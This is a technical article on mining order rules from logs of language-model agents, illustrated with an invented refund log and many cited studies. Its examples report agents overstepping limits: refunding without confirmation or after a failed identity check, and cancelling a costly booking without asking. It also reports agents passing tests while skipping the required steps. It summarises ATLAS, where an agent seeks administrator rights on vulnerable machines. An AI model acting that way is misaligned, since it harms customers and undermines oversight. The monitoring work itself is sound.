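# Mining temporal specifications from the logged runs of language-model agents

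## Temporal rules, program traces and agent logs

In specification mining, a program called a miner takes records of what a system did and infers rules about the system's behaviour that fit those records. A typical rule concerns the order of events. For example, a program must open a file before reading it, or a customer-service system must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. People can write such rules by hand, but often they don't, and the rules they do write go out of date.

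A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, such as a database lookup or a payment. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and feeds back the result, and the model then outputs the next call, until the task ends. Harnesses commonly log these steps, so whoever is responsible for an agent can try mining its logs with the techniques that software engineers developed for ordinary programs. Whether this works depends on how closely agent logs resemble program traces, and on whether a rule that fits the logs is also one that anybody wants.

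### Where specification mining comes from

The term "specification mining" dates from 2002, when Ammons, Bodík and Larus published *Mining Specifications*. Program verification tools search a program's possible executions for violations of a specification, but programmers were reluctant to write specifications. Ammons and colleagues inferred them from executions of existing programs. The goal of generating properties of code automatically is older, and *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Wegbreit and Caplain in the 1970s.

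Their running example is a server that accepts network connections. It should call `socket`, then `bind` and `listen`, then `accept` for each connection, and finally `close`. The example program has a bug that makes it return without closing the socket on one path. If that path is rare, most recorded executions still follow the full protocol, and a miner can condense them into a small automaton, a diagram of states and permitted calls. A verifier can then find the bug by comparing every path through the source code with the automaton.

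Mining specifications from recorded runs only works if the runs are mostly correct. Ammons and colleagues state this assumption as "common behavior is often correct behavior". A program in use has presumably passed some tests, so its mistakes should be infrequent, and their miner removes the transitions that an execution is unlikely to take. *Specification Mining*, a project page on the same work, compares the procedure to a vote on the common behaviour.

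Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, as the paper's formal statement of the problem shows. Let I be the set of all possible traces and C the set of correct ones. The miner receives an unlabelled sample T from I and has to find an automaton that generates exactly C. But if T may contain incorrect traces, the same sample could occur whatever C is. Restricting T to correct traces is not enough either. E. Mark Gold proved that no method can identify every regular language (a set of sequences that some finite automaton generates) from positive examples alone, because any finite set of examples fits both a language that contains just those examples and an infinite language that contains many more. Ammons and colleagues therefore assume that traces are drawn from a probability distribution in which correct traces are likely and incorrect ones unlikely.

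The premise failed at first in their own experiment. They recorded programs for the X11 windowing system and looked for a rule from its conventions manual: a program that claims the selection (the text a user has marked for copying) must pass along the timestamp of the event that triggered the claim. The miner did not find the rule when trained on all the programs, because several traces violated it. An expert then went through 16 programs one by one, inspected the traces that the current automaton rejected, and left out the offending ones. The automaton learned from the remaining traces matched the manual closely. Five programs had broken the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three used the selection for their own communication protocol, a case the manual did not cover. Mining exposed both the bugs and the gap in the manual, but a person had to tell them apart.

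*A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) covers 110 papers on mining specifications for hardware and software. The miners in these papers start from execution traces, source code or earlier specifications. Engineers use the mined specifications to check whether a system implements everything they had specified, to spot unexpected behaviour (including malicious code) and to write documentation.

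### Runs, events and the refund log

A run, or trace, is the recorded sequence of events from one execution of an agent on one task. An event is one abstracted step of a run, usually a tool call with or without its arguments. The alphabet is the finite set of event names that a miner uses.

These definitions apply to both programs and agents. *Software Specification Discovery* (Lo and Khoo) defines a program trace as the series of methods that a program invokes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines an agent trace as a sequence of tool calls, each with a name and arguments, followed by a final reply in natural language. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also includes the result of each call in the trace.

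The examples use a small invented log from an online shop whose agent handles refund requests. The log's alphabet has five events: V (verify identity), L (look up order), C (customer confirms), R (refund) and M (mail). The shop's written policy requires V, L and C, in any order, before any R, and M is optional.

| Run | Events | Label | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V L C R M | good | kept |
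| 2 | V L C R M | good | kept |
| 3 | L V C R M | good | kept |
| 4 | V L R M | good | broken: no C |
| 5 | V L M | good | kept: no refund |
| 6 | L V C R M | good | kept |
| 7 | L C R M | bad | broken: no V |
| 8 | V C R M | bad | broken: no L |

Run 4 is labeled "good" although the agent issues the refund without the customer's confirmation. The error is deliberate, because labels and policies come from different people or procedures and may disagree. All eight runs end with an email, although the policy doesn't mention this pattern.

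### Temporal logic for runs that end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for order in time to propositional logic. Its original purpose was to specify concurrent programs, and its formulas describe infinite sequences. LTLf is the variant for finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi give its syntax and semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

Take a run with positions 1 to n and exactly one event at each position. The formula V is true at a position if the event there is V. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual meaning. The temporal operators work as follows at a position i:

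- X φ, "next φ", is true if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ is true at i or at some later position. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ, "always φ", is true if φ is true at i and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.
- φ W ψ, "φ weakly until ψ", drops the demand that ψ ever come true. It abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

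A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. In run 1 (V L C R M), X L is true at position 1. F R is true at positions 1 to 4 and false at position 5, after the refund. G ¬R is true only at position 5. ¬R U C is true at positions 1 to 3.

Some formulas have a different meaning when runs are finite. On an infinite sequence, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring. On a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ is true at the last position, so G F M holds of every run in the refund log because each ends with M. X φ is always false at the last position, since there is no next event. Bathie and colleagues write X! for this "strong" version and use plain X for a "weak" one, which is always true at the last position.

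LTLf cannot express some properties that automata can, such as a run having even length. But the rules people want for agents often just state which event must come before or after another, and a few formulas cover many of those rules.

### Three templates

A template is a rule with blanks for event names. Filling in the blanks gives a rule that a program can check on any run.

Precedence, ¬B W A, means that no B occurs before the first A. The shop's policy is a conjunction of three such rules:

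(¬R W V) ∧ (¬R W L) ∧ (¬R W C).

The template looks no further than the first A. After one identity check, ¬R W V permits any number of refunds.

The response rule, G(A → F B), means that whenever A occurs, B occurs at the same position or later. Elkoussy and Perez give the agent example G(search → F cite), which requires every search to lead eventually to a citation. Lo and Khoo add an X to their rule for locks, G(lock → X F unlock), so the second event must come strictly later. The two forms are equivalent when A and B are different events, because only one event occurs at each position. When A and B are the same event, G(A → F A) is trivially true, whereas G(A → X F A) is false of every finite run that contains A, because no other A follows the last one.

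Absence, G ¬A, means A never occurs. G ¬R would suit an agent that may answer questions about refunds but may not issue them. Only run 5 of the eight satisfies it.

### Support, confidence and vacuous satisfaction

The rule ¬R W C means that no refund (R) occurs before the customer confirms (C). In run 1, V L C R M, C occurs at position 3, and neither of the earlier events, V and L, is a refund. So ¬R U C is true at position 1, and therefore ¬R W C is too. The refund at position 4 is allowed because it comes after the confirmation.

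Run 5 is V L M. It contains no C, so ¬R U C is false. But none of its three events is a refund, so G ¬R, the other half of the weak until, is true, and run 5 also satisfies the rule. If the template had used U instead of W, run 5 would have failed for lacking a confirmation, even though it had no refund to confirm.

Both runs satisfy the rule, but only run 1 is evidence that the agent waits for a confirmation before refunding. Run 5 satisfies it vacuously because the situation the rule concerns, a refund, never arises. To keep such runs from inflating a rule's score, miners measure support and confidence. Support is the number of runs in which the situation occurs, and confidence is the share of those runs that satisfy the rule. Over runs 1 and 5, ¬R W C has support 1 and confidence 1.

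The share of runs that satisfy a rule can be much higher than the rule's confidence. Suppose an agent issues a refund in three of 100 runs, twice after a confirmation and once without one. The rule ¬R W C (no refund before a confirmation) holds in 99 runs, but in 97 of them it holds vacuously because there is no refund. Its support is 3 and its confidence is two thirds. Every run satisfies a rule about an event that never occurs, but that rule has support 0 and undefined confidence.

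The "situation" depends on the template. For precedence it is an occurrence of B, the event that has to wait, and for response it is an occurrence of A. Absence has no precondition, so every run counts towards its support and none satisfies it vacuously. Support and confidence here always count runs rather than occurrences. In the run A B A, the first A has a B after it and the last does not, so G(A → F B) fails for the run, although it holds for one of the two occurrences of A.

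### How agent logs differ from program traces

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging framework determines the metadata, which includes the type of each operation, the model's identifier and which operation started which. The user's questions, the retrieved documents and the model's messages are free text. In a program trace, the name of the called function can serve directly as the event. In an agent log, the confirmation written as C in the refund log may exist only as a chat message in which the customer types "yes, go ahead", and a person or a program has to recognise it as one.

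Log formats also vary. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses, and found that each source had its own format. Some stored lists of chat messages, others stored records of individual tool calls, and others stored alternating steps of reasoning and action. Some deployed systems log the arguments of a tool call but not the result. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a system that turns agent runs into fixed workflows, explicitly handles this case. Wang and colleagues add that logging methods record inputs and outputs far more consistently than the permissions under which an agent acted. A miner cannot recover rules about authorisation from logs that don't record it.

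Arguments are harder to handle in agent logs than in program traces. Ammons and colleagues needed them because a `close` matters only if it closes the socket that the program opened. Their tool follows a value such as 7 from the call that produced it to the calls that use it, then replaces it with a standard name so that executions with different socket numbers look alike. This works because the same value identifies the same object. But a language model writes many of its arguments as text, and "Alice" and "alice" may be one customer or two. Dropping the arguments is easy and sometimes harmless, but then an agent that verifies one customer's identity and refunds another still satisfies ¬R W V.

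Agents also vary between runs of the same task. Yagubyan ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools had a lower average overlap of 0.69, and the final replies were identical in under 5% of comparisons. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at a high-randomness sampling setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

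Yagubyan also found that tasks with more similar tool sequences had more correct runs, with 90.2% correct in the more consistent half of the conditions and 61.2% in the other half. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which checked whether the agent had called the required tools. Similarity can't replace a rule, though, because a difference that breaks the policy can lower similarity less than one the policy allows. In the refund log, runs 1 and 3 differ only in the order of V and L, which the policy leaves open, and their similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Runs 1 and 4 differ in the missing confirmation, which breaks the policy, but their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

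Some of the variation is useful to a miner. The runs labelled good include both V L and L V, which is evidence that neither order is required. A program that always executes the same two lines in the same order provides no such evidence. Other variation is closer to noise. *TraceCompiler* lists repeated calls after bad arguments, lookups whose results the agent never uses, and conversations that mix unrelated requests.

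In an ordinary program, the source code fixes which orders of calls are possible, so a verifier can check a mined rule against every path through the code, including paths that no recorded execution took. The code has also usually been through some debugging, which is the reason for expecting common behaviour to be correct. An agent has no such code. Unless the harness imposes an order, the model may call the tools in any order, and an instruction in the prompt makes some orders more likely without excluding the rest. The nearest equivalent of source code is the text that defines the agent's role and tools. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) applies process mining, a set of methods for reconstructing workflows from event logs, to recorded runs and also uses a language model to look for the sources of variability in the agents' written specifications.

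The usual tests also do less to justify the assumption of correctness. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one, the agent searches and reads the files before answering. In the other, it gives the identical answer without retrieving anything. Both runs pass a test of the final answer, so a large collection of successful runs may still contain a common but wrong procedure.

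Finally, the agent that produces the logs changes. Replacing its model or editing its prompt can shift its behaviour, and engineers have no record of the difference comparable to the old and new source code of a program. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models write out plans more often as they work (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and describe their own checking less (−0.53). These findings concern working style and do not show that the order of tool calls shifts in the same way, but they make it risky to assume that rules mined from one model's runs describe its successor's.

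The alphabet can change. Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Self-Rewriting System*, point out that research on changing business processes mostly assumes a fixed set of activities, while a deployed agent system may add, modify or retire its own tools and roles. They consider it an open question how to define a frequent pattern when event names appear, disappear and change meaning. Even a small change can hide violations. If the shop replaces its refund tool with separate tools for full and partial refunds, and nobody updates the alphabet, R never occurs again. Every new run then satisfies ¬R W V vacuously, even if the agent pays out money without checking who is asking.

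## Turning raw logs into sequences of events

Someone has to choose the alphabet of events before mining starts, and that choice limits what mining can find. If the events don't include order numbers, for example, mining can't find a rule about order numbers, however many runs the log holds. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds this dependence into its theory of agents by deriving a finite model of an agent relative to an abstraction function, which maps each detailed configuration of the agent to one of finitely many abstract states.

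### What an event can contain

Log records often hold more than a tool call's name, arguments and result. Those that Darbari and colleagues describe also include the caller's role, the latency, the class of any error and a pointer to the step that started this one. The miner needs one name per step, so somebody has to decide which fields go into it. A successful refund of €30 for order 2 could become any of these events:

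| Alphabet | Event | A rule it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | R | no refund before an identity check |
| Name and outcome | R-ok | no successful refund before an identity check |
| Name and order | R(2) | no refund of order 2 before the customer confirms order 2 |
| Name and size of payment | R-small | no large refund before a manager's approval |

Recording the outcome of each call matters when calls fail. Suppose the agent tries to issue a refund without an identity check, the payment system rejects the call, and the agent then verifies the customer and tries again. With tool names alone, the run is L C R V R M, which breaks ¬R W V. If events also record outcomes, the run satisfies ¬R-ok W V, because the only successful refund comes after the check. Which verdict is right depends on whether the shop objects to the attempt or only to the payment. A rule about R-ok also suits auditing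 better than blocking, since a program must permit or block a call before the call has an outcome.

Another choice is whether to count text as events. *TraceCompiler* accepts messages, summaries of the model's reasoning and human approvals as events alongside tool calls. In the refund log, C may exist only if messages count. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the conversation. A language model reads all the sessions, writes a shared list of activities and labels each reply with one of them, so that differently worded requests for a booking code become the same event. For a simulated airline agent, one such list had 46 activities, including requests for confirmation. Tests aimed at these activities exposed faults, such as an $8,872 booking that the agent cancelled without asking the customer to confirm.

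But text events record only what somebody wrote. As Lin and colleagues point out, if a tool silently changes the amount of a refund, the change doesn't appear in the conversation. Likewise, a message that a refund is on its way doesn't prove that it was paid.

### Too coarse and too fine

Suppose the shop's engineers merge V and L into one event Q, "read customer data". Run 7, which lacks the identity check, and run 8, which lacks the order lookup, both become Q C R M. All eight runs now satisfy ¬R W Q. The rule about identity checks can no longer be expressed, because the alphabet has no separate event for them.

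In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how a coarser event alphabet affects failure prediction. They mined automata from twelve public datasets of agent runs, with alphabets of 6 to 42 events, and used them to predict which runs would fail. They also tried an alphabet that kept only the role behind each message, such as user, assistant or tool. On the four datasets where this left at most three events, the finer alphabet predicted failure better by 0.05 to 0.20 AUROC. (AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random failing run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance.) On the other datasets the difference was smaller than 0.05.

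Replay fitness, the share of a run's events that a mined automaton can follow in order, stayed at 0.999 or higher with every alphabet tested. High fitness is no evidence that an alphabet is fine enough, because with three event names an automaton can follow almost any run. *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models* (2017) describes a similar problem in business processes, where mined models can allow too much behaviour when logged events don't match the activities that people recognise.

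An alphabet that is too fine makes most events rare. With the refund log's five events, the precedence template has 5 × 4 = 20 instances that use two different events. If the shop handles 1,000 orders and includes the order number in L, C and R, the alphabet grows to 3,002 events and the template to about nine million instances. Most of these have almost no support, since a given order's refund typically occurs in a single run. A rule that names a specific order also can't be applied to new orders.

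### One confirmation, two orders

Add a ninth run to the refund log. The customer has two orders and confirms a refund for order 1, but the agent refunds order 2:

V L(1) L(2) C(1) R(2) M

If we keep only the tool names, this run becomes V L L C R M, which satisfies ¬R W C. In the original eight runs, the rule had support 7 and confidence 6/7, because only run 4 issued a refund without a confirmation. The ninth run raises the confidence to 7/8, even though it contains the mistake that the rule should prevent.

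Keeping the order numbers exposes the mistake but makes the events rare. Splitting the run by order avoids both problems. For each order, the program keeps the events that concern it and those that concern no particular order, then drops the number:

- Order 1: V L C M
- Order 2: V L R M

The first sequence satisfies the rule vacuously because it contains no refund, but the second breaks it. If each sequence counts as a run, the rule has support 8 and confidence 6/8. The alphabet still has five events, so a rule mined from old orders applies to new ones. Ammons and colleagues gave sockets standard names for the same purpose. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against behavioural specifications, also checks order separately for each object. If an agent must validate a file before using it, the system checks for an earlier validation of that particular file.

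V and M belong to the whole conversation, so copying them into both orders' sequences counts one identity check twice. Splitting by order also hides a limit of one refund per conversation, because each sequence contains the events for only one order. If a log mixes several customers, the program has to split it by customer as well.

The order number may also be missing from the event. A customer who types "yes" confirms whatever the agent last proposed, so the program has to take the number from the previous message. *VIGIL* treats a condition on an argument as false if the event doesn't include that argument. Under that convention, a bare "yes" would not count as confirming any order, so a run that followed the policy would appear to break it.

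### Fixed extraction rules

The simplest way to produce events is with a program that applies fixed rules. Cho and colleagues, for example, use the tool's name as the event whenever a message contains a tool call. *VIGIL* maps different forms of the same action to one kind of event, such as reading a file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. It also identifies arguments by name rather than position.

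Fixed rules give the same result every time and people can read them, but how many steps they can label depends on the logs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system with 18 labels that uses a language model only when the rules can't label a step. In a harness with named tool calls, the model had to label 0.94% of the steps. The other harness used raw shell commands, which the rules first had to split into parts and strip of wrappers such as `timeout`. In that harness, the model had to label 1.18% and 1.62% of the steps in two agent configurations but 31.17% in a third, so the harness alone doesn't determine how many steps the rules can label.

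Extraction rules can also create regularities that don't come from the agent's behavior. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) divides coding runs into five phases and labels edits as "debugging" if they follow a failed test. A miner that received these phases as events would find, with confidence 1, that validation always precedes debugging, but only because debugging is defined that way.

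### ATLAS: categories from a language model

Some logs have no useful list of tool names. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. It writes shell commands and receives free-form output. A language model builds the alphabet in three stages:

1. The model reads interactions from all runs in batches and proposes categories for the commands and the outputs. An output category combines the value of the information with its subject. EXPLOITABLE_SUDO, for instance, marks output which reveals that the agent may run commands as administrator.
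2. The model merges categories that mean the same thing, since the first stage produces redundant names.
3. The model goes through each run and assigns every step a command category and an output category from the merged list. If the answer has the wrong format, the program asks again.

Each pair of categories is one event. The learning algorithm Alergia then turns the sequences of these events into a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each transition.

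Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, using DeepSeek V4 Flash both as the agent and for the abstraction. They tested the chains by using them to advise two smaller models, which made 60 attempts under each condition. The best method tracked each model's position in the chain and suggested one command at a time. It raised the success rate from 5.0% to 28.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 1.7% to 38.3% for one with 14 billion. Giving the models the most common successful path in advance raised the larger model's rate only to 11.7% and lowered the smaller one's to 1.7%.

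These results are indirect evidence that the categories preserved something useful, since the advice would probably not have helped otherwise. However, the best method also detected dead ends and discouraged repetition, which may account for part of the gain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not measure how often the labels were correct, and the retries in the third stage repair only the format, so a well-formed but wrong label passes through. Such a label may waste one turn when it is used to advise an agent, but it can hide a violation when the log is used for mining.

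### TriCEGAR: a tree of questions

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tool names and learns to distinguish the situations in which the agent uses each tool. At every call, it records variables that the developers selected, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. A decision tree sorts these records by yes-or-no questions, called predicates, and each leaf of the tree is an abstract state. A miner could combine the tool name with the abstract state, so that a refund in the state "confirmed" and a refund in the state "not confirmed" become different events.

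The program picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the agent's next tool call. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each possible next call. A question's information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by group size.

In the original refund log, let V, L, R and M be tool calls, and let C set a variable "confirmed". The 29 tool calls then divide as follows:

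| Situation before the call | V | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Not confirmed | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The entropy is 2.00 bits before the split. After the split, it is 1.00 bits for the 12 calls in the first row and 1.66 bits for the 17 in the second, a weighted average of 1.39, so the gain is 0.61 bits. The same calculation for a variable "verified", which V sets, gives a gain of 0.45 bits. The program would therefore select the question about confirmation, although the policy requires both steps.

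Information gain measures how well a question predicts what the agent does, which may differ from what the agent should do. Suppose the agent issues refunds regardless of whether the order matches the confirmed one. Asking whether the order numbers match would not help predict the next call, so the question would have zero gain and the tree would leave it out. The abstraction would then hide any refund issued for the wrong order.

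A second mechanism, which in January 2026 existed only as a design, is meant to correct trees that are too coarse. The program checks a property on the mined model. If the model contains a violating path that no recorded run supports, some leaf has probably merged different situations, and the program splits that leaf with another question. The prototype at that time learned a tree and periodically rebuilt it from newer runs, but it could not yet ask questions about text.

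Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from random file operations and 1,000 with inserted anomalies. The prototype detected traces with an abnormal length or an abnormal ratio of reading to writing, but it raised many false alarms about the ratio. They give no rates, and suggest that some abstract states were too general, which the missing loop should fix. Because the operations were random, the results may not apply to runs of a language model pursuing a task.

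### When a step gets the wrong label

A language model's error rate in labelling steps depends heavily on the labels. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares a model's labels with those of three human annotators on 200 runs of coding agents, using small fixed sets of action types and failure stages. The model and the annotators agreed on about 94.2% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.929 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Zhao and colleagues had a model assign steps to broader kinds of behaviour and compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps. Kappa was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding, which covers exchanges with users and the environment. The sample is small, but the gap is plausible because a command usually shows that an agent is running a test, while distinguishing reasoning from planning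 requires interpretation.

People disagree about such labels too, especially finer ones. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy of 10 actions and 46 sub-actions in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. When two of the researchers independently coded 20 sentences from research papers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions.

Even at a low rate, labeling errors add up over a run. If each label has an independent 5.8% chance of being wrong, a run of five steps has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and a run of 20 steps has a 30% chance. Many of these errors are harmless, because a rule depends only on the events it mentions. But in a small log, a single error can change a rule's confidence. In run 4, the customer never confirms. If the model mistakes "I'd like my money back" for a confirmation, the run becomes V L C R M, and the confidence of ¬R W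 C over the original eight runs rises from 6/7 to 1. If the model instead overlooks the confirmation in run 1, the confidence falls to 5/7.

Consistent labeling errors are worse than occasional ones. If a model labels every request for confirmation as a confirmation, an agent that always asks before acting but never waits for an answer will appear to follow the rule "get confirmation before acting" with perfect confidence, and collecting more runs won't help.

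Cho and colleagues tested the effect of random errors on automata. Replacing 10% of the events with others from the same alphabet lowered replay fitness by 0.20 on average over four datasets. Swapping neighbouring events at the same rate lowered it by only 0.04, since the automata often allowed both orders. A precedence rule is more sensitive to swaps, because a single swap of C and R turns a run that follows the rule into one that breaks it.

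The most useful check for the shop would be to compare a sample of the C labels with the conversations, including some where the model found no C. This is easier if each event links to its raw record. *VIGIL* keeps such links, so a reviewer can trace a violation to the events that caused it.

### Logs of several agents

An agent that makes one call at a time produces events in a definite order. If one agent checks identities and another issues refunds, we have to merge two logs whose clocks may disagree. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats a timestamp t as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the clock's possible error. Suppose the logs place the identity check V at 120 milliseconds and the refund R at 180. If ε is 20 milliseconds, the intervals are 100–140 and 160–200, so V came first. If ε is 50 milliseconds, the intervals are 70–170 and 130–230, which overlap, so we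 can't tell from the timestamps which came first.

Messages between the agents may show which event came first. If the payment agent received a report of the identity check before it issued the refund, V came before R whatever the clocks show. Vector clocks track this order. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent, raises its own at each event and attaches all the counters to its messages. The receiver sets each of its counters to the larger of its own value and the one in the message. According to *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (2017), event a happened before event b exactly when none of a's counters is larger than the matching counter of b and at least one is smaller.

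With the identity agent's counter written first, V has the counters (1,0), sending the report has (2,0), receiving it has (2,1), and the refund, R, has (2,2). So V happened before R. Without the report, R would have (0,1). Neither (1,0) nor (0,1) precedes the other, so the order of V and R would be unknown. The method needs a counter for every participant, which adds a lot of overhead in large systems. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) discusses hybrid logical clocks, which have less overhead, but finds that they can't detect when a clock error has reversed cause and effect.

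When a log doesn't determine the order of events, choosing any single sequence is arbitrary, as *eST² Miner* (2025) points out for business processes. Trying every possible sequence takes a lot of computation. If two agents each log ten events, and neither agent's events depend on the other's, the events can be interleaved in 184,756 ways. To test a rule that V must precede R, a miner can instead check whether V happened before R, and set the run aside as undecided if the log doesn't establish which came first.

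Even the true time order of events is sometimes the wrong one to use. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, describes a testing agent that reports a pass to a merging agent. A later test fails, but the merging agent merges the code before the second report arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a monitor would count the merge as a violation. Bollig therefore evaluates rules only on events that the deciding agent could have known about. This is fair for a rule about that agent's conduct, but the sorted log gives the better verdict if the rule is that no failing code may enter the product. Bollig also requires the test result to concern the same version of the code as the merge, just as a confirmation has to concern the refunded order.

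Even a reliable order of events doesn't show that one step justified the next. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the steps that influenced a decision from the evidence that supports it. If a sequence records only tool names, the identity check (V) comes before the payment (R) even in a run where the check failed and the agent paid anyway.

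## Deciding which runs count as good

A label marks a run, or one step of it, as good or bad. Some miners use no labels and assume that most runs are correct. Others look for rules that good runs satisfy and bad runs violate. Some algorithms tolerate a few labelling errors, but consistent errors bias a miner towards a different rule.

Suppose the shop labels the runs in the refund log by their result. A program checks afterwards whether the right amount went to the right person. In run 7 the agent paid someone who wasn't the account holder, and in run 8 it paid the wrong amount, so both are bad. In run 4 the agent skipped the confirmation, but the customer did want the refund and the amount was correct, so the program labels the run good. Among the runs that contain a refund, this many keep each rule of the written policy:

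| Rule | Runs labelled good | Runs labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| ¬R W V (identity check first) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| ¬R W L (order lookup first) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| ¬R W C (confirmation first) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

The shop intends the third rule, ¬R W C, as much as the other two, but the labels are evidence against it because both bad runs satisfy it and one good run violates it. A miner that searches for a formula true of every good run and false of every bad one has to reject this rule, and can return (¬R W V) ∧ (¬R W L).

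### Benchmark scores

Most agent benchmarks score a run by its result. τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the final database with the expected one or checks assertions written for the task. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench grades a change to a record by checking the request the agent sent, and never reads the record afterwards. Such checks take almost no effort to run, but somebody has to write them. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Sharma, Barke and Zorn counted 1,145 hand-written criteria for 93 τ²-bench tasks. A shop whose agent serves real customers doesn't have expected results to check its runs against.

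The scores err in both directions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models read every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its solution. In seven more, the task was impossible, for instance because a search engine required a CAPTCHA. In total, 15.3% of the failure labels were wrong. The errors included 5 of the 23 labels from WebArena, which partly matches the text of answers, but none of the 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in a business system.

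Ungraded runs can also be recorded as failures. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public leaderboard for airline customer service. One agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only 51% of its runs were graded, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database. The rule passes those tasks whenever the database is unchanged, so a run in which the agent does nothing also counts as good.

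Liu also found errors in the event sequences. The grader works out the expected result by replaying a reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment appends the replayed actions to the agent's log. These actions appear in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the log contains the complete reference sequence. Rules mined from such records partly describe the procedure of the benchmark's writers.

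Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a related fault that caused failed runs to be labelled successful. After scoring a run, the reward function of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, leaves the database in the state that the reference solution produces. This does not affect the benchmark's own software, but Chen's harness scored each run a second time after it had ended, and so graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. When Chen replayed the tool calls of all 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, which means that three in ten of the runs labelled successful had failed.

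### Approvals and rejections by users

Many harnesses ask the user for approval before executing a risky call. The miner can use the answers as step labels with no extra labeling work, but users have to answer the prompts. Each answer records whether a user let one action go ahead at one moment.

A user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was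 arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher. Even a much higher rate would leave approvals weak evidence. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and users approve all the safe ones. If they refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.87%.

Some approvals involve no decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) partly blames user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents working on users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects.

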